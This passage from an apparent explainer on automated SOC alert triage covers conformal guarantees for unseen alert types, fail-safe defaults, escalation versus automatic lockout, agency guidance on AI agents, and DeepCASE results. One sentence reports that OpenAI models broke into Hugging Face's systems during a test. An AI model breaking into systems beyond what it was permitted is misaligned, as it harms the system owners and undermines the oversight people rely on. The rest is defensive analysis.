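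The flow experiment does not show what these rates would be on real alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies in their survey had been tested in working SOCs, and that evidence on how well methods transfer between environments is still lacking. Ndichu and Ozawa's test measured how a classifier scored alerts with new identifiers, not whether a separate detector could recognise them.

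### Novelty, malice and disguise

Harmless alerts can be as unfamiliar as attacks, so how much an unfamiliarity flag should change the decision depends on how often each kind of alert is unfamiliar.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 alerts are attacks, and a detector flags five of them as unfamiliar, along with 1% of the harmless alerts. About one flagged alert in 200 is then an attack, far above the earlier break-even of 1 in 5,000, so reviewing the flagged alerts would be worthwhile even though almost all of them are harmless. But if attacks are no more likely to be unfamiliar than harmless alerts are, a flagged alert has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack as any other. This may happen when a company moves its staff to new software, because the move makes much harmless activity unfamiliar.

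Attackers can also avoid looking unfamiliar. An intruder with a stolen password can sign in from the employee's own city during working hours, and every field of the resulting alert will look ordinary. Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately alter an unfamiliar sample to resemble a known class. Even without deliberate disguise, an intruder's EMAIL_OTP alert will look familiar if analysts have already labelled several hundred alerts from new employees with the same field values.

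Franc and colleagues, extending a 2022 result by Fang and colleagues, prove that no method can use familiar data alone to learn a nearly optimal rule for every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. For example, suppose half of a company's familiar alerts arrive during the day and half at night, and the system must answer at least half of them. The best rule answers only daytime alerts if all unfamiliar alerts arrive at night, and only night-time alerts if they all arrive during the day. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot help the team choose between the two rules.

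The proof rules out a guarantee for every kind of novelty, but a detector can still work well when its assumptions hold. The identifier lookup depends on unfamiliar alerts having new identifiers. The first EMAIL_OTP alert has one, so a list of old identifiers is enough to catch it.

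## Can a statistical guarantee cover a kind of alert never seen before?

A list of old identifiers would keep Monday's alert open, but it doesn't limit how many attacks the software closes overall. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that can. It works with any classifier, even one whose scores aren't true probabilities. However, the limit holds only if new attacks resemble past ones in a particular way, and attacks behind a new alert type may not.

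### Ranking a new alert against past attacks

The team first needs a *calibration set* of past alerts that analysts have labelled and that the classifier did not train on. To limit wrong closures, it uses only the attack alerts in this set. The classifier gives each of them a threat score, which is higher the more the alert looks like an attack. When a new alert arrives, the software calculates its *p-value*:

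p-value = (1 + number of calibration attacks that scored no higher than the new alert) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of attacks in the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this formula in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* as a test for outliers, which are cases that come from a different source than a reference set. If the reference set is past attacks, a small p-value is evidence that the new alert is not an attack. The software closes the alert if the p-value is at most β, a limit the team chooses.

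Suppose the company has 999 calibration attacks, and seven of them scored 0.08 or lower. Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert, which scored 0.08, has a p-value of 8/1,000, or 0.8%. If β is 1%, the software closes it.

If a new attack doesn't differ systematically from the 999 past ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The software closes the alert only if its score is among the lowest ten, which happens 1% of the time. Over many attacks, the average false-negative rate is therefore at most β.

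This argument assumes *exchangeability*. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. If the attacks' scores are exchangeable, nobody could tell from the scores which attack came last. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

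The limit is equally safe with a good or bad classifier, but a better classifier saves analysts more work. With random scores, the software would close about 1% of attacks and about 1% of harmless alerts, so analysts would still have to read nearly everything. A good classifier might close 60% of the harmless alerts under the same limit.

The limit also applies to the share of attacks that get closed, not the share of closed alerts that are attacks. If 1 in 1,000 alerts is an attack and the software closes 1% of attacks and 60% of harmless alerts, about 1 in 60,000 closed alerts is an attack, well below the break-even of 1 in 5,000 in the earlier cost example. If half of all alerts are attacks, about 1 in 61 closed alerts is an attack. A team therefore can't choose β without some idea of how common attacks are.

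### What "on average" allows

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, but the team has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that an "unlucky" set can give invalid results for as long as the team uses it. With 199 independent calibration attacks and β at 1%, the true false-negative rate has about a 9% chance of being above 2%. With 999 attacks, that chance is below 1%.

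Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. The adjustment can make the test less powerful, so the software would close fewer harmless alerts. The guarantee still requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases.

### A new type that always scores low

Suppose that β is 1%, and a new alert type appears that makes up 1% of all attack alerts. Its attacks always score below the point at which the software closes alerts. Out of 10,000 attack alerts, the results would be:

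| | Attack alerts | Wrongly closed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| New type | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All types | 10,000 | 199 | 1.99% |

The software closes every attack of the new type, but the overall share of attacks wrongly closed rises only from 1% to about 2%. A team that checked 200 attack alerts would expect to find about four wrong closures instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

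The guarantee fails here because the calibration set contained no attacks of the new type, so past and new attacks are not exchangeable. But restoring exchangeability would not necessarily protect the type. If it had always made up 1% of attacks, its low scores would be in the calibration set as the lowest 1%. The software closes alerts that score as low as the lowest 1% of past attacks, so it would still close almost every attack of this type. The guarantee would nevertheless hold, because the share of all attacks closed would be 1%.

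If the overall false-negative rate is limited to β, the rate for a type that makes up a share *s* of attacks can be as high as β/*s*. At β = 1%, that is 2% for a type that makes up half of all attacks and 10% for one that makes up a tenth. If a type makes up 1% or less, the classifier can miss every attack of that type and still meet the overall limit.

Xie and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers that return a list of possible labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the software can only list labels it has already seen, the actual probability can fall below the target by as much as the chance that the next label is new. With a 99% target and a 1% chance of a new label, it could be as low as 98%. In one of their examples, the next label is new half of the time, so a method with a 90% target can be right at most half of the time.

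Low scores for unseen attacks also occur in practice. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) tested three common classifiers on two public collections of network records. It studied ordinary probability calibration, not conformal prediction, and measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. In the first collection, whose test data include attack types missing from the training data, the gap rose from at most 0.007 on familiar data to between 0.170 and 0.209. The classifiers labelled unfamiliar attacks as normal with high confidence.

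The second collection has the same attack categories in its training and test data, and its gap stayed between 0.025 and 0.068. A separate model detected clear differences between training and test data in both collections, so such differences alone were not enough to predict the failure. When Alalawi left out one attack family at a time, performance fell substantially for the family hardest to separate from harmless traffic, but not for the family least like the other attacks. The first collection is a cleaned-up version of data from a 1999 competition, so its rates are a poor guide to current alerts.

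### Estimating how much is still unseen

A team can sometimes estimate how often something new will turn up. The *Good–Turing estimator*, which statisticians developed for counting unseen species, estimates this rate as the share of observations that belong to a species seen only once. If 20 of 1,000 past attacks used a technique that appeared only once, about 2% of future attacks should use a technique that hasn't appeared at all.

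Xie and colleagues turn this estimate into a p-value for the hypothesis that the next label is new. In the example, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 2.1%. Their software adds a placeholder meaning "something not seen before" to its list of possible labels, and removes it only when the p-value is small enough. With a cutoff of 1%, the placeholder would stay on the list for every alert.

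A second version also uses the alert's contents. Of the 20 one-off cases, it counts only those that resemble the common techniques at least as closely as the new alert does. If five do, the p-value is 6/1,001, or 0.6%, and the software can remove the placeholder. An alert that looks very ordinary can then get a definite answer, while an odd one keeps the placeholder.

This method still assumes exchangeability. It can allow for a rare technique that has been in use all along but has not yet appeared in the company's records. The cloud-login rule could not have raised any alerts before the company switched it on, so the number of one-off cases in last month's records does not help predict how many alerts the rule will raise this week.

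### Calibrating each alert type separately

A stricter approach compares each new alert only with past attacks of the same type. The formula stays the same, but *n* is now the number of labelled attacks of that type. The first EMAIL_OTP alert has no past attacks to be compared with, so its p-value is (1 + 0)/(0 + 1) = 1. That exceeds any limit below 100%, so the software can't close the alert, whatever its score.

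Under the formula, the software doesn't close alerts of a new type, so the team needs no separate novelty detector or special instruction for them. The formula doesn't determine whether the software should escalate or pause these alerts.

By the same arithmetic, at β = 1% the software can't close any alert of a type until that type has 99 labelled attacks. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of labelled attacks, and it doesn't fall to 1% until *n* = 99. Even then, the software can close only alerts that score lower than all 99.

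A team that wants 95% confidence in its own calibration set, rather than a guarantee on average, needs about three times as many, assuming that the attacks are independent:

| Limit on the false-negative rate | Attacks needed for the average guarantee | Attacks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Few alert types would meet these requirements. If 1 in 1,000 alerts of a type is an attack, analysts would have to review about 99,000 of them to find 99 attacks. At eight minutes each, that is 13,200 hours of work. In the Sophos dataset, only about 40 alerts per category, on average, led to investigations over six months.

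More awkwardly, a type that never signals an attack can never qualify for closure. If a backup program triggers the same rule every night for years, analysts may dismiss thousands of alerts without finding one attack. The p-value stays at 1 because harmless alerts don't enter the formula. Yet under the earlier assumptions, about 15,000 harmless alerts in a row are good evidence that closing the next one is worth the risk. A team would need a second way to qualify a type for closure, based on how rare attacks are within it.

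Pooling similar types can reduce the number of labels needed. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier method that groups similar labels and puts rare ones in a shared group. Twenty alert types with five attacks each would provide 100 attacks, enough for a 1% limit. But each type makes up only 5% of the group's attacks, so its own false-negative rate could be as high as 20% even if the group meets the limit. If the team also puts brand-new types in the group, the software can repeat the original failure by closing their alerts based on other types' attacks.

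Alalawi's results suggest that far fewer labels can sometimes help. About 100 labelled records from the changed data gave most of the reduction in average calibration error. Those records included harmless traffic as well as attacks, so they would be much easier to collect than 99 attacks of one type. However, a lower average error does not guarantee a limit on missed attacks of any particular type.

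### Attacks that never enter the calibration set

Calibrating each alert type separately still depends on exchangeability within each type. If attackers start using a new technique that triggers an old rule, the software will compare those alerts with attacks that used older techniques. Revising a rule without renaming it can cause the same problem.

The labels can also break exchangeability, because a calibration set contains only the attacks that someone recognised. Suppose analysts recognised 880 of 1,000 attacks of one type, in line with the detection rates of experienced analysts mentioned earlier, and the 120 they missed had the lowest scores because they looked the most innocent. With 880 calibration attacks and β at 1%, the software closes an alert if no more than seven of those attacks scored as low or lower. Among the next 1,000 similar attacks, it would close the 120 or so that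 look most innocent and a few more, for a false-negative rate of about 13%.

This is a worst case, since analysts also miss attacks for reasons unrelated to the score, such as haste. But automatic closing makes the bias more likely, because the lowest-scoring attacks get no label unless analysts review a sample of closed alerts.

### Transcend and Transcendent

Some security researchers have used conformal p-values to detect when the data no longer match the training set. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for malware classifiers, and *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a faster system called Transcendent.

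Both systems use an ordinary classifier to choose a class, then test how well the new case fits that class. The p-value is the share of calibration cases in the predicted class that fit it no better than the new case. Suppose a classifier labels an alert harmless, and four of 1,000 harmless calibration alerts fit the harmless class at least as badly. The p-value is 0.4%. If the threshold for harmless alerts is 5%, the system rejects the classifier's answer and leaves the alert for further examination.

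A small p-value allows the software to close an alert under the closing rule, but in Transcendent it stops the system from accepting the predicted class. This is because the closing rule compares the alert with past attacks, while Transcendent compares it with the predicted class.

The result depends on how the system measures fit. For a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary, Barbero and colleagues illustrate a measure based on distance from the boundary, in which cases close to it fit worst. An unfamiliar alert far from the boundary on the harmless side would be an excellent fit by this measure, but a poor fit by others, such as distance from the centre of the class.

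Barbero and colleagues evaluated Transcendent on about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, roughly a tenth of which were malicious. They trained and calibrated it on the apps from 2014 and tested it on those from the following 48 months. The classifier's F1 averaged about 0.48 without rejection, 0.53 when cases were rejected according to its own probabilities, and 0.95 on the cases that the best version of Transcendent accepted. That version splits the training data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and accepts an answer only if it passes most of the ten resulting tests.

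These results showed that the method could work on gradually changing data, which the original test of Transcend had not established. That test combined two separate collections of apps. Barbero and colleagues found that its training and test data differed much more than their own did, which would have made changed cases easier to spot. The original method also required retraining the classifier for every calibration case. They estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data, compared with 11.5 hours for their fastest version.

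Transcendent offers no guarantee about missed malware. Barbero and colleagues chose its thresholds to maximise F1 on accepted cases while rejecting fewer than 15% of calibration cases. As the apps changed, rejections rose from about 20 a day to an average of 26. Herzog and colleagues cite Transcendent's month-to-month changes in rejections as an example of how a fixed threshold can drift from its target rate.

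Barbero and colleagues also tested CP-Reject, an earlier method that uses conformal prediction to limit the average number of errors among accepted answers. On the Android apps, F1 was similar for accepted and rejected answers, so the method did not separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. They attribute this to exchangeability failing. CP-Reject used a different classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, but the theory would predict this result for data that change over time.

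### Two limits and a deferred middle

The closing rule limits missed attacks but does not determine what happens to the alerts it doesn't close. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, adds a limit on false alarms among the alerts that the software escalates automatically. The software closes low-scoring alerts, escalates high-scoring ones and leaves the rest to an analyst. If the calibration data can't support one of the limits, the software stops making the corresponding decision automatically.

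In a simulated SOC, with both error limits set at 1%, the system decided 73.7% of alerts automatically. It closed 1.01% of attacks and escalated 0.99% of harmless alerts. About 49% of the alerts it left to analysts were attacks. These figures combine results from ten trained versions of a software agent on two datasets.

A separate experiment moved four classifiers from one public collection of network traffic to another. After recalibration with labelled data from the new collection, the worst-affected classifiers left between 79% and 99% of cases to analysts. The loss of accuracy therefore led to extra work instead of missed attacks. But these rates were measured after recalibration. They don't show how many attacks the classifiers would have closed using the old thresholds before then, when an unfamiliar alert type poses the greatest risk.

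The preprint's limits also apply to attacks as a whole and to harmless alerts as a whole, so they don't cover a rare type of attack on its own.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) likewise finds that recalibration can restore the guarantee without restoring a useful answer. After classifiers were recalibrated for network traffic that attackers had altered, their lists of possible labels remained close to a single label on one dataset. On two others, the classifiers often ranked the right label low, so the lists had to grow longer to include it. According to the study, a high escalation rate may also come from the recalibrated threshold and not from an attack, so a team should first check the rate on clean traffic.

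The study recommends recalibrating in response to observed changes in the data instead of on a fixed schedule. A company could treat the launch of a new rule as such a change, but it would need labelled alerts from that rule to recalibrate. Until those labels arrived, software using one calibration set for all types would still give Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert a p-value of 0.8% and close it.

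## Does the fail-safe principle favour escalation?

Computer security has a long-standing principle for cases nobody planned for, called *fail-safe defaults*. It is one of eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for controlling who may use stored information. Under this principle, a system should grant access only where someone has explicitly permitted it, so it refuses any request that no rule covers.

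Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for refusing access by default. In a large system, designers will fail to think carefully about some items, and it is safer to refuse access to those. Mistakes are also easier to find, because an error in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone entitled to enter, who complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which people may not notice in normal use.

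A system *fails closed* if it refuses access when something breaks, and *fails open* if it allows access. For example, an electric door lock that stays locked in a power cut fails closed. A firewall (a filter between networks) that lets all traffic through when its software crashes fails open.

Whether a default is safe depends on the harm the designer wants to prevent. A locked shop door protects the stock but could trap people in a fire. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit as an example of a fail-safe default, because it lets people out in an emergency without letting outsiders in.

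### Closing as a form of permission

Closing an alert resembles granting access, because the activity continues and nobody examines it. By the same reasoning, software should leave an alert open unless it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless. AIDA's Judge follows a slightly looser version of this rule.

Suppose the company is choosing between two rules for closing EMAIL_OTP alerts. A personnel rule would close an alert only if the personnel system lists the account's owner as a new employee. An address rule would close any alert unless the sign-in came from a known attacker's address. Both would close the new employee's alert, but the address rule would also close the intruder's alert if nobody had reported the intruder's address.

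The rules also fail differently. If a programmer misspells a field name and every lookup comes back empty, the personnel rule closes no alerts, while the address rule closes all of them.

Some vendors advertise the stricter approach. D3 Security's *The Most Dangerous Answer in the SOC Is a Confident One* recommends a hard rule that weak or missing evidence never closes an alert. If a tool does not respond, the software retries a limited number of times, then gives the alert to a person with a record of what it tried and what is missing. The company offers no test results to support this position. The record would still be useful, because an analyst who knows that only the personnel lookup failed can repeat that one step.

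D3 also argues that a tool with 99% accuracy would mishandle 100 of 10,000 alerts a day. But in a SOC where 0.01% of alerts are attacks, nearly all of those mistakes would be false alarms.

### An escalated alert stops nothing

Refusing access stops the activity immediately, even when no analyst is available. Escalating an alert only requests a review, so a SOC that does nothing else still fails open, in the sense that the activity can continue. For example, the sign-in has already succeeded when the EMAIL_OTP alert is raised, and the account keeps working while the alert waits for an analyst.

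The value of escalating an alert depends on how much harm a review can still prevent, which is likely to be less if the intruder has had a day instead of five minutes. With the earlier costs, a review that would prevent all of the loss is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 5,000. For a late review that would prevent only 20% of the loss, the chance must be above 1 in 1,000.

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper contains a closer parallel to alerts, *compromise recording*, which means keeping a reliable record that a breach has happened instead of preventing it, for example by logging when someone last used each file. They thought such a record might help if it was tamper-proof and reached the file's owner. But computer systems rarely relied on this method, they wrote, partly because a clever attacker could remove the evidence.

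An alert is a record of this kind, and the Target breach suggests that it does little good until somebody acts on it. Keeping it open preserves the chance that somebody will. An analyst who later investigates a related alert is more likely to look at an open EMAIL_OTP alert than at one that software has marked harmless.

### Different defaults for verdict and response

A SOC could make escalation work more like refused access by attaching a response to it, such as disabling the account whenever the software escalates an alert. The intruder would lose access at ten o'clock, but so would the new employee. If the company were moving 5,000 people to new accounts that week, the software could lock them all out.

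The verdict and the response are separate choices, and each combination has different consequences:

| Verdict and response | If it is the new employee | If it is the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert, take no action | No cost | Keeps the account, and nobody looks |
| Keep it open, take no action | One unnecessary review | Keeps the account until an analyst acts |
| Keep it open, block administrative changes | One unnecessary review, usually no disruption | Keeps the account but can't use it to create others |
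| Keep it open, disable the account | Can't work until an analyst acts | Loses the account at once |

Suppose that disabling the account costs $200 in lost work if there is no attack. If there is one, disabling the account now prevents $2,000 of damage during the hour's wait for an analyst. Disabling it is then worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 11, whereas a review is worthwhile above 1 in 5,000. Between those thresholds, keeping the alert open for review and leaving the account active is cheaper. If the attacker could do $50,000 of damage in that hour, the threshold for disabling the account would fall to about 1 in 251, so a team might accept more lockouts to stop a fast attack.

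In April 2025, an automatic response to apparent false alarms locked legitimate users at numerous organisations out of Entra ID, a Microsoft service that staff use to sign in. Administrators found the lockouts after Microsoft introduced a component called MACE Credential Revocation over a weekend. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, the component checks whether users' passwords have leaked and flags those users as high risk. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that many administrators suspected false alarms because the affected accounts had unique passwords.

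Microsoft blamed an error in how it logged the tokens that keep users signed in. Cancelling the affected tokens set off false warnings of leaked credentials. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users* says the warnings were issued between 4:00 and 9:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April.

In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one administrator describes being locked out on the Saturday. According to the audit log, the component appeared in the organisation's system at 05:00:42 UTC and acted on the administrator's account at 05:01, so nobody had time to check its verdicts first. The lockout came a day before the warnings that Microsoft described, so the token error may not explain every lockout.

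The Entra alerts concerned leaked passwords rather than an unfamiliar alert type in a SOC, and one incident does not show how often automatic blocking goes wrong. But if the same false alarms had only gone to analysts, they would have wasted some of the analysts' time instead of locking people out of their accounts.

A wrong response can be more serious where computers control physical equipment. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* that refusing access may no longer be a sufficient safe default for connected devices, cars and planes. For example, cutting off a suspicious connection to a pump might protect the network but leave the operator unable to control the pump. In December 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and agencies from other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational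 Technology*, on AI in industrial systems. The agencies emphasise human decisions and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

### Official guidance on uncertain cases

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to configure AI agents to stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations. They also advise against letting agents take high-impact actions without prior human approval. Their advice covers language-model agents in general, not alert triage in particular.

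An instruction to stop when uncertain works only if the agent can detect when it is uncertain. The agencies acknowledge that developers typically don't train language models to identify questions beyond their knowledge. A classifier that gives the EMAIL_OTP alert a score of 0.08 also gives no sign of uncertainty. The agencies also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a case needs human approval, which is more useful here. A team could follow this advice by requiring a review for any alert type that analysts have never judged, whatever the software's score or stated confidence.

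In guidance from 27 May that addresses security teams more directly, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. For uncertain cases, it suggests that AI propose containment measures for human responders to review. It also warns of *oversight fatigue*, a risk that grows if a person must review every uncertain case.

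The directorate is less cautious about closing alerts. In its example of a SOC, a platform gains the organisation's confidence partly by suppressing false alarms, with no special treatment for unfamiliar types. Automatic closing could also pass the test of being narrow, approved in advance and reversible, because an analyst can always reopen a closed alert. But analysts are unlikely to reopen an alert they have never seen.

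The same guidance includes questions for vendors, such as how a product handles unseen attack techniques and what it does when its confidence is low. Asking these questions before buying could reveal a default that nobody at the company had chosen.

In July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. In triage, this would mean that the software could not automatically close a new type of alert at first, however well it handles older types. In advice that New Business published, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects agents to be most useful for repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks. A new alert type may be repetitive, but nobody understands it well yet.

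NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing its own guidance. A preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists sorting alerts and automated lockdowns among the possible uses of AI in defence. It advises organisations to keep checking whether these tools are mature enough for their needs. A summary of the draft in the National Law Review adds that organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves defensive ones.

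### Attackers who know the default

If a SOC escalates every unfamiliar alert, an attacker can trigger many of them to keep analysts busy while the real intrusion happens elsewhere. The joint guidance describes a similar attack on AI agents, in which unexpected inputs use up computing resources. Analysts' time runs out much sooner, since 60 alerts at eight minutes each fill one person's working day.

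Closing unfamiliar alerts whenever the queue is full would make this attack more effective, because the attacker would only need to fill the queue. Analysts can instead treat a sudden surge in one alert type as a single urgent case and leave its alerts open while they investigate. They might still miss a real attack if they examine only a few of the alerts. But a flood of false alarms does far less damage when it only takes up analysts' time than when each alert also disables an account, because the attacker could use automatic disabling to lock out the company's staff.

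An attacker can also try to avoid the default by imitating familiar activity. The agencies warn that someone who steals a trusted agent's identity can evade detection tools tuned to normal behaviour. Escalating unfamiliar alerts won't catch this attacker, and the extra reviews leave analysts less time for the familiar alerts the attacker is hiding among.

This is a good reason to also review a sample of closed familiar alerts, as Sophos does, but a weaker reason to close unfamiliar ones. An outsider often can't tell which activity a company's classifier has learned to treat as normal, and imitating that activity can limit what the attacker does.

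### When nobody is available

A small company may have no analyst on duty at night, or none at all. If the software escalates an alert at two in the morning and nobody reads it until nine, an intruder has seven hours to act. The software's verdict makes no difference until someone reads the alert, so what the software does by default in the meantime matters more. Blocking administrative changes until the morning would limit the damage without locking out a genuine employee.

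The company could also pay an outside firm to monitor its alerts, or have the software phone someone about the types of alert that could signal the most harm. If the company can do none of these, escalating an alert offers little more protection than closing it.

The directorate recommends testing how security work continues, and who receives escalated cases, when an AI tool fails or produces unreliable results. A small company could trigger a harmless test alert of a new type on a Saturday night and time how long someone takes to read it.

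### New alert types that aren't worth a review

Some new alert types don't justify an analyst's time. Suppose a new rule reports expired security certificates on office printers, and the worst likely loss from ignoring an alert is $500. A $20 review is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 25. A team could reasonably close these alerts from the first day.

The fail-safe principle allows a classifier to close an unfamiliar type of alert if someone has explicitly permitted it. Someone who reads a printer rule before switching it on and decides to close its alerts has given that permission. The default then applies only to alert types that nobody has considered. The vendor's severity label is not enough to justify closing alerts, since one labelled minor may be the only trace of a serious intrusion.

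Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They advised reviewing any design that violates one, to make sure that the designers have accounted for the trouble or that it is unimportant. The printer alerts could pass such a review. The company never reviewed its decision to close Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert, because nobody knew there was a decision to make.

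## How is a cautious default run without overwhelming analysts?

A team that keeps unfamiliar alerts open still has to deal with them, and reading all 5,000 sign-ins from the earlier example would take 667 hours. The team therefore needs ways to settle many alerts with a few decisions. It must also prevent software from closing any alerts in the meantime without someone's permission.

### How DeepCASE passes alerts to a person

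With DeepCASE, analysts judge alerts in groups, and judge individually those that fit no group. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) calls each alert from a detector an event. For each event, the software collects a *context* of up to ten earlier events on the same machine within the past day.

A neural network then predicts the event from its context, weighting each earlier event by relevance so that the weights add up to 1. If the network gives the event that happened a probability below 0.2, the software adjusts the weights to see whether the probability rises. If it stays below 0.2, the event goes to an analyst.

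The software compares the remaining events by their weights. Suppose two alerts about regular outbound connections both follow an unusual upload and a visit to a new website. The weights on those events are 0.60 and 0.40 for the first alert, and 0.57 and 0.43 for the second. The distance between the alerts is the sum of the differences, 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. This is within DeepCASE's limit of 0.1, so they match. An alert with weights of 0.50 and 0.50 would be 0.20 from the first and would not match it.

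DeepCASE groups similar events and sends analysts any that don't fit into a group of at least five. Analysts read a sample from each group, such as ten events, and assign the group a risk level. Later events that match the group get the same level, and DeepCASE discards them only if analysts judged the group harmless.

DeepCASE also refuses to classify an event if the event or its context includes a type that was absent from training, according to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025). This rule would keep Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert open whatever came before it. It would also send analysts any familiar alert with a new type among the ten events before it, so a burst of new alerts can add familiar ones to the queue.

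### Results on 10.5 million events

Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million events of 291 types, which 20 organisations' systems produced over five months. The data came from Lastline, a security company that employed three of the researchers. They used the first month to form and label groups and the later months for testing:

| What happened to events in the later months | Share |
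|---|---|
| Matched a labelled group | 86.72% |
| Formed new groups, from which analysts would read ten events each | 4.55% |
| Went to analysts individually | 8.73% |

DeepCASE could place 91.27% of events in a group, a share called its *coverage*. It reduced the number of events analysts had to inspect by 90.53%, and underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.01% of the events it covered.

The remaining 9.47% is still a lot of work. The results imply a test set of about 7 million events, which would leave about 666,000 for analysts, or 5,500 a day across the 20 organisations. At eight minutes per event, each day's share would take more than 700 hours. Van Ede and colleagues suggest that existing filters could remove some of these events, but their workload figure also leaves out about 164,000 events that DeepCASE automatically labelled high-risk or as attacks, only a tenth of which belonged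 at those levels.

DeepCASE underestimated the risk of 47 of the 6.1 million events it labelled automatically. That rate is reassuring, but the many harmless events lower it. Of the nearly 35,000 events that carried medium risk or higher, DeepCASE labelled 32, or about 0.09%, as informational. The mistakes included the first detection of a backdoor program called Bladabindi, which had no earlier events as context.

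One organisation produced about two thirds of the events and four fifths of the attacks, so the averages mostly describe its network. The study also gives no separate error rate for alert types that first appeared after the first month.

Grouping alone accounted for much of the saving. A simpler method that matched exact sequences of events without a neural network handled 75.70% of events automatically.

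### When nearly everything is harmless

Teuwen and colleagues ran DeepCASE on about 24.5 million alerts collected over five weeks from an educational institution's network. The data contained no security incidents, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts. They copied some of these into the training data to give DeepCASE attacks to learn from, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar attacks.

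They wanted to measure the effect of *label imbalance*, the difference in size between the classes. For *a* harmless alerts and *b* attack alerts, their measure is 1 − 2/(*a*/*b* + *b*/*a*). It is 0 when the classes are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. The original data scored about 0.99995. The researchers then reduced the imbalance by removing the alerts of noisy rules, as SOCs do, and ran DeepCASE on each version. These are averages over five runs:

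| Filtering of noisy rules | Harmless alerts left to analysts | Attack alerts left to analysts | Attack alerts recognised | Attack alerts labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104,133 | 610 | 2 | 3 |
| Light | 171,200 | 606 | 3 | 7 |
| Medium | 23,855 | 281 | 334 | 0 |
| Heavy | 11,642 | 174 | 441 | 0 |

Without filtering, DeepCASE left almost every attack alert unclassified instead of closing it. But it recognised almost none of them as attacks, so analysts would have had to find 610 attack alerts among more than 104,000 harmless ones. After heavy filtering, DeepCASE recognised most of the attack alerts and left analysts far less to read.

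Teuwen and colleagues compared several features of the data and found that label imbalance had by far the largest effect on a score that penalises both missed attacks and wasted reviews. They could not fully separate this effect from that of imbalance among the alert types, which changed at the same time. Filtering also carries a risk, because a disabled rule can no longer catch anything. Filtering removed none of the alerts from the ten replayed attacks, but that is a small sample.

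DeepCASE's settings did not carry over either. The best settings found for this network were a confidence threshold of 0.05 and distance limits between 0.75 and 1. A limit of 0.1 allows 5% of the weight to fall on different earlier events, whereas a limit of 1 allows half. A team that adopts the software therefore has to check how cautious its own settings are.

### Permission to close, one type at a time

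A SOC can add a simpler safeguard to any classifier by keeping a list of alert types that software may close. Alerts of any other type stay open. Each entry records the detection rule's identifier and version, the network it covers, the conditions for closing, and the person who approved it. If someone rewrites the rule, its approval lapses until a person reviews the change. If the list fails to load, the software closes nothing.

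Such a list need not create much work. Reviewing all of the roughly 2,400 alerts in Sophos's rarest categories, at eight minutes each, would have taken about 12 hours a week across all the client networks in its dataset. The software could still close alerts in the common categories, once someone had approved those categories. But a new type that arrives in large numbers, like the cloud-login alerts, would take analysts a lot of time to review.

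### A trial before approval

Before approving an alert type, the team can run a trial in which the software records what it would have done but closes nothing. Analysts judge the same alerts without seeing the software's answers, and the team compares the two sets of decisions. Under a cautious default, analysts would have to review these alerts anyway, so the comparison adds little work.

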